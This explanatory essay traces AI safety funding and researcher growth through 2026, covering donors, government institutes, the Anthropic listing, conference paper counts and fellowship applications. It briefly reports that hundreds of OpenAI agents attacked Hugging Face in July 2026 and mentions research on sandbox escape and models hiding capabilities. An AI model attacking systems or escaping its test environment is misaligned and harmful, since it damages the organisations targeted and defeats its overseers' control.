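Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but within a few years he had become more worried about its dangers. The institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, was funded by small donations and a few larger ones from people such as Jaan Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky persuaded donors by argument, since there was no accident to point to. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all of the field's work on a combined budget of only $1.75 million.

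Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015, shortly after the Future of Life Institute held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. It awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. The book, the conference and Musk's existing concern about AI led to the field's first large grant programme.

The money took a while to reach researchers. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, about $2.6 million of the $6.56 million the field spent in 2016 resulted from Musk's decision in early 2015. More than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme by then, though most were tiny. Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical team, with the equivalent of three or four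 full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 because it thought the stakes were high and the field was neglected, an argument Karnofsky later published. Coefficient Giving says the work felt highly speculative at first, and that the foundation could not find enough talented people or a clear strategy. The foundation kept funding it anyway, and by about 2023 had given roughly $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of all its grants.

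A much faster donor arrived in February 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how this hurt nonprofits that had counted on promised grants, and how money that others had already received was clawed back in the bankruptcy. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

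FTX money for AI safety research came and went because one donor had a fortune and then lost it. AI had not hurt anybody badly in 2022, and it did not become safer when FTX failed.

The funding record before ChatGPT suggests that people will pay for AI safety research before harm is visible. Spending doubled in 2015 and again in 2016 without a disaster. The main donors had made their money from Facebook, Skype, PayPal, Tesla and cryptocurrency, not from AI. But spending was easy to double when the whole field cost less than a large house in San Francisco. Even the FTX boom brought in only tens of millions of dollars, which is a lot for theoretical research but very little by the standards of government spending.

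### Governments moved faster than donors in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX went bankrupt. The statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley Park summit both followed within a year. If alarm alone drove private giving, donations should have been very high in 2023.

In July 2023, one analyst projected that the main philanthropic funders would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. Others who followed the field doubted the fall would be that large, because the projection probably underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. But several people who made or sought grants reported that money had become scarcer than good projects. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million, received around 600 applications. FTX's collapse explains part of the shortage. Open Philanthropy also had too few staff to assess applications, with only one grantmaker working mainly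 on technical safety in September 2023.

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. This was about $125 million, more than all the grants in the 2024 estimate combined, though the government could spread it over several years. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and use AI, so not all the money was for preventing catastrophes. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. The institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, also has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders.

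The United States also announced a safety institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a twelfth of the British sum. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it must also serve as the industry's contact in government, assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. AI systems were becoming more capable when this happened, so elections can redirect public safety money even if nobody has found that the danger has shrunk.

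Some AI safety funding that looks public came from a private donor. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, planned to spend $20 million on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

AI companies also paid for a few grants to outsiders. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a safety fund of just over $10 million. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants of its own that December. Manifund found that the joint fund had named no new grantees in 2026 and seemed to be winding down.

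So the alarm of 2023 brought in new funders before AI had done any visible harm on a large scale. Britain is the clearest case, because its government had no wealth from AI to donate and had previously shown little interest in the subject. The British case is also hard to reconcile with the strict version of the claim that politicians pay only after a disaster. British politicians seem to have responded to a product that millions of people could try and to warnings from scientists they trusted.

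### The doubling of 2025

Coefficient's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, before any AI agent had broken into a well-known company. Its technical safety team increased its giving from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants.

Coefficient Giving attributes the second increase mostly to better AI, because researchers could run more useful experiments on more capable models. In early 2025, its technical team concluded that the field was short of money and people rather than promising research directions, so it published a detailed call for proposals and simplified grant approval. Fear may have contributed, but the increase was mainly the effect of having working systems to study.

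Several other funders gave more or began giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. The research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments from five main supporters that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Not every fund grew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn pays for, organised $41 million in grants in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year. In 2025 it gave $1.2 million in 20 grants. When it closed in August 2026, its managers blamed institutional difficulties rather than a lack of interest. An independent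 researcher who needed $25,000 could therefore have struggled to get funding in 2025, even though the field's total funding was at a record high.

Coefficient grew partly because its donors were giving away their fortune faster, for reasons unrelated to AI. Stanford PACS (2026) quotes Cari Tuna as saying that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their whole fortune. Donors on such a plan give more each year even if their opinions stay the same. Tuna and Moskovitz still had to choose AI safety over malaria, but they had made that choice years earlier.

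The timing doesn't rule out a delayed effect of the alarm in 2023. Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers then, and hiring and training them takes time. By November 2026, 43 of Coefficient's 119 grantmaking staff were on AI-focused teams. If the foundation hired some of them because of the events of 2023, part of the money from 2025 should be attributed to that alarm. More than a year also passed between Musk's gift and his grantees' spending.

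### What the July breach changed

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and one of the investigators, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

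The breach fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed a particular company, and the public learned of it at about the same time as most politicians did. Smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta kept the subject in the news, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew more attention.

Funding rose steeply after the breach. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Anyone who saw only the monthly totals would probably conclude that the breach had frightened Coefficient's donors.

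But the increase had started earlier. By 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Observer had reported on Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, up to $160 million for a new alignment research group called Resolution. The foundation had also sped up its approvals that spring, so that a typical grant now needed the agreement of only one person besides the investigator. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the July version of Manifund's digest published on LessWrong, already forecast that Coefficient would more than double its giving in 2026. Foundations can rarely prepare hundreds of millions of dollars in grants within six weeks of a surprise, although Coefficient approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute 12 days after the first conversation.

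In a September post, Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for its hurry. Its head of AI grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI systems that write software on their own, AI companies' growing revenue and daily experience of using AI. The foundation also expected new donors and wanted the field to be ready for them. In the post, it mentioned the breach only when describing Redwood Research, which helped investigate it.

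Stated reasons can be incomplete. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but six months later it was on course to nearly triple. The breach may have been part of what changed. Redwood is the most suggestive case. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Soon afterwards, Coefficient announced more than $70 million for the group over two years. Redwood's part in the investigation probably helped its application, but Coefficient had been funding it long before and also praised its earlier research.

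A better sign of the breach's effect would be money from people who had not given before, for problems that the breach exposed. There was some of both:

- In September, Mercor, a company that supplies training data for AI, committed $5 million to safety research. Its topics include "sandbox escape", in which a model gets out of the closed environment that its developer uses for testing.
- In October, Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, spread over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
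- In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, partly for work on loss of control and cybersecurity. His foundation had been making grants since 2023, so he was not a new convert.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections between rival AI labs. The inspections are meant to deal with risks such as models escaping from tests. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million of it.

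The fund's main grant round does not appear to have been another response to the breach, since it had closed in April. The fund had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million, and at the end of September it recommended $63 million. Tallinn's part was $34.1 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended the year before. The increase came from a second donor, Moskovitz, who supplied the other $29 million and had been funding AI safety since 2015.

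### A listing worth $1.5 trillion

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports. Its seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth about $112 billion at that price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value tripled in less than a year without any founder promising a larger share. Several of the founders and early staff had already signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Wealth gave them far more to donate to causes that already interested them.

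Very little of this money could have reached safety researchers by the time of the listing. Anthropic sold almost all of the 980 million shares on offer, while existing shareholders sold 23.65 million, worth about $2 billion. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's next quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, price and date of their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further release dates well into 2027 that depend on the company's results.

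Some employees had sold shares earlier. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a buyback in May 2025, worth several hundred million dollars, in which each person could sell up to $2 million of shares. In February 2026, staff could sell another $6 billion. About half of the company's employees take part in a scheme through which Anthropic matches their share donations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Some of this has probably gone to safety groups, but no public record shows how much.

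In October the company also promised to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund might support nonprofits, pay groups of people directly or help workers who lose out to AI, but Anthropic did not single out safety research.

Forecasts of yearly giving are even further removed from money that researchers have received. Berger told Smith that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan stresses that this is a projection, covers every cause, and assumes both OpenAI and Anthropic will list their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier roughly estimated at least $37 billion. Only a fraction would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model that defines safety narrowly, forecasts $6.84 billion a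 year, nearly all of it from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In that model, most of the money becomes available in 2028.

| Amount | What it is | How firm it was in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $112 billion | 80% of the Anthropic founders' stakes, for any cause | Pledge, at the listing price |
| About $75 billion | 5% of Anthropic's shares, for public benefit | Corporate promise that needed stockholders' approval |
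| $40 billion a year | Extra American giving to all causes | Forecast |
| $6.84 billion a year | Giving to AI safety, narrowly defined | Forecast |
| Over $1 billion | Coefficient's AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grants for 2026 | Commitments, partly for later years |
| $9.15 million | BlueDot Impact's 1,276 small grants for AI safety and biosecurity | Awarded, almost all of it in 2026 |

Past promises are a reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute had $665 million from its cryptocurrency gift, and one advance projection put its 2024 grants at $30 million. It gave an estimated $5 million that year and $7.08 million in 2025, though it also spends money on its own work. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this apparently never happened. In KSL, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that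 few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

However, expected donations can change what current donors do before the money arrives. Coefficient is expanding partly so that organisations will be large enough to use the new donations well. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biological detection project, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. Both are spending sooner because they expect other people to become donors. Anthropic's success therefore probably increased safety funding in 2026 before most of its employees could sell their shares.

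### How much was alarm and how much was wealth

Manifund's estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. They are rough, and some are targets rather than grants. Longview's $200 million for 2026, for example, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The estimates are still good enough to show which kinds of funder were growing.

Coefficient accounts for 46% of the increase. Coefficient, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation founded in 2019, together account for nearly two-thirds. All four were funding work on AI risk before the incidents, and most were doing so before ChatGPT. The July digest had already noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

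The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another fifth. It was expected to give about $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025, and its money comes directly from the rising value of an AI company. In June, before the breach, it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so some of the money falls outside AI safety research. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

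After the breach, Nvidia, Mercor and Beckers committed perhaps $65 million a year, if Nvidia's computing power is worth what the company says. That is about a twentieth of the increase. Even if the breach also persuaded existing donors to give a few hundred million dollars sooner, most of the growth in 2026 would have happened without it.

AI wealth explains more than the incidents do, but less than one might expect from the size of the Anthropic fortune. The OpenAI Foundation's fifth is the clearest part. Anthropic employees may have contributed to the growth at Longview and elsewhere, though advisers seldom name their clients. The Astralis Foundation is a counterexample because it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It raised and spent $30 million in its first 18 months, and by August 2026 it had already raised $60 million for that year from more than a dozen donors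 in several countries. Its growth can't have come from Anthropic shares, so concern about AI seems to be spreading among donors who don't work in the industry.

Most of the money came from patrons who had accepted the argument years earlier and now thought they had less time. Coefficient's staff were reacting to visible signs of capability, such as AI agents writing software, which had not hurt anyone. In the record to November 2026, visible threats played a small role if only harm counts as a threat, but a large one if startling products also count. The British government's £100 million was likewise a response to startling products.

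Four months is a short time to judge the breach's effect on funding. Legislatures set budgets once a year, and Musk's gift didn't show up in researchers' spending until 2016. New public money for AI safety might not appear until 2027 or 2028. By then Anthropic's employees will be free to sell most of their shares, and it will be much harder to tell how much of the growth in funding came from fear and how much from the employees' wealth.

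## What has moved researchers into AI safety

A foundation can approve a grant in a few weeks, but a researcher who wants to work on AI safety may have to leave a job, learn a new subject and find funding. People disagree about why researchers do this. If it takes a visible threat to move them, the field should have stayed tiny until AI models became frightening, and most newcomers should be worried about AI. If interesting problems and paid jobs are enough, many newcomers may not have thought much about catastrophe.

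### Papers at three conferences

The best yearly figures come from a 2026 project covering all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

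| Year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, a little over fivefold, before ChatGPT could have influenced any of them. By 2025 it had reached 744, more than fifteen times the 2022 figure. The conferences were also growing, so safety's share of their papers is a fairer measure. That share nearly tripled in the first period and grew about sixfold in the second.

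If the number of safety papers had kept growing at its 2019–2022 rate, there would have been about 256 in 2025. There were nearly 490 more than that, making up two-thirds of the year's total. But the early growth rate depends heavily on the 2019 count of nine papers. Growth measured from 2020 is much slower and would have led to only about 120 papers in 2025. The field was growing before the alarm of 2023, but by either estimate that earlier growth accounts for less than half of the 2025 papers.

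The big jump came in 2024 rather than 2023. Authors submit papers months before a conference, so many of the 2023 papers were already under way when ChatGPT came out. For the same reason, the 2026 figures can't show any effect of the attack on Hugging Face that July.

The figures may overstate the growth. Authors use abstracts to advertise their work, so if safety became fashionable, some may have started describing ordinary robustness work as safety. A definition written in 2026 may also miss safety papers from 2019 that used different vocabulary. The project leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, and it doesn't measure how relevant a paper is to catastrophic risk. Silva's count shows a similar jump in 2024, but Silva used much the same method.

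The project then searched the papers' full text for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve did, so the number without a link rose from 4 to 804. The project estimates that it missed about 10% of links to the organisations on its list, far too few to change this result.

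Most of the recent growth therefore came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Patrons may have helped by paying for the early papers that later researchers built on, but they don't seem to have paid directly for most of the new papers.

The number of papers also doesn't measure how many people have moved into AI safety. Someone who normally works on image recognition might write one paper on tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules and then go back to image recognition. That paper counts the same as one by someone who left a job to work on safety permanently.

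### Staff at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical research.

This definition is narrower than the conference count's because it includes only people at organisations the author could identify as working on AI safety. It misses most of the outside researchers who wrote the 804 papers. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation.

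On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years while safety papers rose fifteenfold. The doubling is uncertain because the author found more organisations the second time. In the new list, organisations founded by the end of 2022 account for 386 of the 604 technical FTEs in 2025. If those organisations already had their 2025 staff numbers at the end of 2022, the total grew by only 56%. The true growth was probably higher, since many of them started small. The author's model doesn't account for this, and gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

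A commenter noticed that the author kept revising past numbers upward, apparently because he kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. The commenter suggested that if this continues, the true number today may be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate.

About 243 of the 604 technical FTEs on the list were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The largest of these was Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50. The British government created it during the alarm of 2023, so the alarm led to jobs that brought some people into the field, whatever their own reasons for applying. METR, with 31, is a less clear case. It became independent in 2023, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* traces it to an evaluation team at an older research centre.

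There is no comparable count for late 2026. In October, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that two to three thousand people were working full time on trying to make AI go well. BlueDot Impact's undated page *Startup studio* had earlier listed about 2,000 people working full time on AI safety. "Making AI go well" could cover more jobs than AI safety does, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the field grew after the summer's incidents.

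### More applicants than places

Application numbers show how many people want to enter the field, including those who never get a job in it. The clearest figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors.

MATS had about 94 applicants for its first full-scale programme in summer 2022, 461 for summer 2023 and 2,203 for summer 2026. The 2022 figure is an estimate based on the 31 fellows reported in MATS's *Summer 2022* and the 33% acceptance rate given in a discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. The 2023 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. The 2026 figure comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which also reports 126 offers that summer.

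Applications to MATS rose about fivefold in the year ChatGPT came out, and nearly fivefold again over the next three years. The first increase fits the idea that ChatGPT alarmed people, but MATS had also first opened applications in summer 2022, when few people would have heard of it. Later cohorts had more places and better-known mentors. Interest grew during 2023 even though FTX's collapse had left less private money for the field.

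About 94 people had applied to MATS before ChatGPT existed, three times as many as it had room for.

Kidd reports that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow about 19-fold over five years and the number of researchers about threefold. If Kidd's figures are right, the field was turning away more and more people who wanted to enter, and more public alarm would mostly have added applicants rather than researchers.

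Some applicants were also open to work other than quick experiments. In summer 2026, 687 of the 2,203 applicants selected MATS's theory track as one of their interests, and 1,683 selected the empirical track. Applicants could pick several tracks, so some of the 687 may have preferred other work. But nearly a third were at least willing to do theory, a far larger share than the conference papers would suggest.

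BlueDot Impact's numbers are harder to interpret because they cover people it trained rather than people who applied. It reports 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 for 2026, though the last figure may be a running total. Its capacity also grew. According to its *Who we are*, by the end of 2023 it could start a new course every month instead of every four or five months. At the start of 2023 it did no marketing, and people heard about its courses by word of mouth.

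BlueDot's 2022 AI alignment course received 450 applications and accepted 342 people. A later evaluation found that the share of them working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. According to the evaluation, about 20 of the 105 people who moved into the field did so because of the course, and the other 85 would probably have done so anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The course cost £440 per student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20, which is very cheap for a new researcher if the attribution is right. However, many of the 105 may have found jobs only after ChatGPT's release, when more were available.

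### What the newcomers believe

No representative survey seems to ask AI safety workers why they joined the field, and individual accounts differ. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a humanities graduate who later worked in communications at Britain's AI Security Institute, said in an interview that she became interested in 2023 after coming across warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Shapira, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). The founders of GovAI, a research group on AI policy, did not need such a warning. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the belief behind its founding a decade earlier, that AI would probably transform the world, as "speculative at the time".

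The most informative evidence on recent entrants is a dispute in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. One critic claimed that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended both an early cohort and a 2025 one thought this was "somewhat true" and had met fellows who had apparently never considered the question, but thought most fellows were very worried. In an informal poll, a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book about AI and extinction.

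Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had worried about AI for years, and that once those people had been through the programme, each larger cohort had to include more people who were new to the subject. This could have happened without anyone lowering their standards.

If this is right, worry about extinction mattered most to people who joined early, when the threat was least visible, and other motives became more important as the field grew. The opposite would be true if people mainly joined because they had seen the danger. But the evidence is only a few people's impressions of one programme, MATS, which selects partly for technical skill, so its fellows may be less worried than its applicants.

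### What it costs to change fields

Researchers who are worried about AI can still have good reasons to keep working on their current topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, examines how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a particular topic, and Myers compared those topics with applicants' earlier publications to see how far each applicant was willing to move for a chance of funding. He found that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of expected funding.

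A $500,000 grant that a scientist has a 20% chance of winning has an expected value of $100,000, before accounting for the weeks spent writing the proposal. A funder who wants people to move may therefore need to offer much more than the move costs, or make the grant easier to win.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost to funders. His estimates are for biomedical scientists, and nobody has produced equivalent ones for AI safety.

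Scientists who do move tend to produce less influential work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those the same author had cited in recent work. The resulting pivot score ran from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

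In 2020, about 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were in that top group, compared with about 2% of papers with the largest pivots. The gap had widened over five decades and appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage.

Researchers who move may differ from those who stay, so the raw gap doesn't prove that moving caused the weaker results. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new areas. Some researchers had to change direction after papers they had relied on were retracted, and their later work suffered. COVID-19 pulled many others into research on the virus. COVID papers were usually cited a lot, but authors who had moved further to write them did worse than those who had moved less.

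This may explain why so much growth came from outside the safety organisations. A researcher who already trains language models can write a paper about making them refuse dangerous requests and cite much of the same literature as before. Moving to the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents would be a much bigger change, with fewer citations and fewer obvious employers. Young people have less to lose than experienced researchers with established reputations, which fits the large number of applicants to training programmes.

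METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in September 2026 that the organization was struggling to find enough researchers even though it had raised a lot of money, Business Standard reports. MATS was turning away nearly 95% of its applicants at the time, but an applicant fresh from university can't necessarily judge whether a frontier model is hiding what it can do.

### Pay

Frontier labs can pay researchers well to move into AI safety. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reported that OpenAI was offering a safety researcher $295,000 to $445,000 a year. The job was partly about AI systems that improve themselves, and the listing mentioned problems that "might exist in the future, but might not exist now". Two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, then, OpenAI was prepared to pay a very large salary for work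 on dangers that were not yet visible. The listing also included practical tasks, such as stopping people from corrupting the data that models learn from.

Trainee pay allows a closer comparison, because labs and nonprofits recruit similar people for short fellowships. Anthropic pays its American fellows $3,850 a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. That is about $16,700 a month, compared with $5,000 at MATS.

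The real gap is smaller, because MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, and its fellows work partly in expensive cities. Anthropic offers about $15,000 a month for computing, compared with $8,000 at MATS. Even if housing, meals and travel were worth another $5,000 a month, a MATS fellow would receive well under two-thirds of what an Anthropic fellow does.

Higher pay makes it harder to tell why researchers choose safety work. Someone who takes a safety job at a lab may be frightened of AI, want to work with the best models, or want the salary. Researchers who choose safety over ordinary research within a lab may give up little or no pay. IBTimes UK describes OpenAI's offer as what a senior machine learning engineer at a frontier lab would earn.

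Some funders try to help people outside the labs afford the move into AI safety. BlueDot Impact offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field. The money could help someone with little savings or a family to support, but it can't replace a professional reputation built in another subject.

### Worried people who stayed put

After the incidents of July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories warn of a real risk that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research.

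The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown, and signing it didn't require anyone to change jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees could sign without defying them. Zvi also points out that it avoids describing the full threat to human existence, which let people with different fears sign. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI want a way to slow it down later, but not that any of them moved into safety research. Some of them presumably worked on safety already.

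A few people have left capabilities work out of concern about AI. Zvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast. But the safety field gains a researcher only if someone like O'Callahan then takes a job in it.

By November, people already in the field were much more frightened. Paul Christiano, who had been an optimist in 2019 and was now on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and others, but calls the community "a small world" and reports that most of its members expected such dangers to be years rather than months away.

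Readers and listeners outside that world were slower to act. On 30 November, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urged the audience of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to switch to AI safety straight away. She said many of them already believed AI could go very badly soon, yet quite a few had the same plans for next year as they would have had five years earlier. Some were doing other work they thought important, such as saving children's lives. Their delay suggests that fear is not enough to move people, since it should have moved this group first.

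It is too early to conclude that the incidents drew nobody into AI safety. MATS closed applications for its autumn programme on 7 June, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives 3 May as the deadline for OpenAI's programme. Both deadlines fell before the breach. Only later application rounds could show its effect, and their numbers were not yet public in November.

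### Fear or something to study

Models that anyone could study and alarm about AI both arrived with ChatGPT, and the number of safety jobs grew soon afterwards. No causal study has separated their effects on people's careers.

AI Impacts' surveys of authors at leading machine learning conferences provide some evidence of when researchers' opinions changed. In 2016, 49% said society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time. That share had risen to 69% by the summer of 2022 and was 70% in late 2023.

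Support among researchers for giving safety more attention rose a lot before ChatGPT and hardly at all in the year after it. The number of safety papers grew slowly in absolute terms while opinion was shifting, then very fast after it had levelled off. If opinion had been the main thing holding researchers back, we would expect many more papers in 2022. It seems more likely that many researchers already thought safety deserved more attention, and started working on it themselves once they had models to test.

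Most of the people AI Impacts invited to its surveys didn't reply, and those who care about safety may have been more likely to. The surveys can also miss an increase in concern, since someone who merely agreed in 2022 that safety deserves more attention could have been frightened enough to change careers in 2023 and still have given the same answer.

An older count also suggests that technology matters, because researchers took up the problems AI created as it became more useful. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched research databases for papers up to 2019, defining the field broadly to include ethics, privacy and fairness. They found a marked increase from 2015 and attributed much of it to practical uses of AI in areas such as medicine and transport. Longer-term topics, such as making sure that people can interrupt an AI system, received less attention.

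A better test would compare researchers who faced the same frightening news but had different access to models. When Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in early 2023, only university groups with enough computing power could examine it in detail. If alarm was the main cause, groups with and without that computing power should both have written more safety papers, whereas if access was, the increase should have been larger in the well-equipped groups. Those groups differ in other ways, so a good study would also have to check whether their work on other topics was already growing faster.

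We would learn little from such a study about abstract theory, which needs hardly any computing power. For theory, it would be more useful to know what happened to the 651 people who selected the theory track at MATS and received no offer. If most of them went on to do other research because nobody would pay them to do theory, then a lack of visible danger did not keep them out.

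## Fields whose funding followed a disaster or a near miss

Healy and Malhotra found that flood and storm damage brought American counties more relief but not significantly more preparation. But the United States did set up or expand programmes on asteroids, biological threats, earthquakes and computer break-ins after frightening events. In all four fields, some researchers were already at work beforehand, but funding arrived anywhere from a few weeks to many years afterwards.

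### What happens to alarm

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public alarm about a domestic "crisis" comes less from changes in real conditions than from a regular cycle of interest and boredom. This issue-attention cycle has five stages. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage the costs become clear, and in the fourth interest declines, partly because another issue is starting to alarm the public. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm usually survive.

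A research field may therefore need public attention only for long enough to get an office and a line in the budget.

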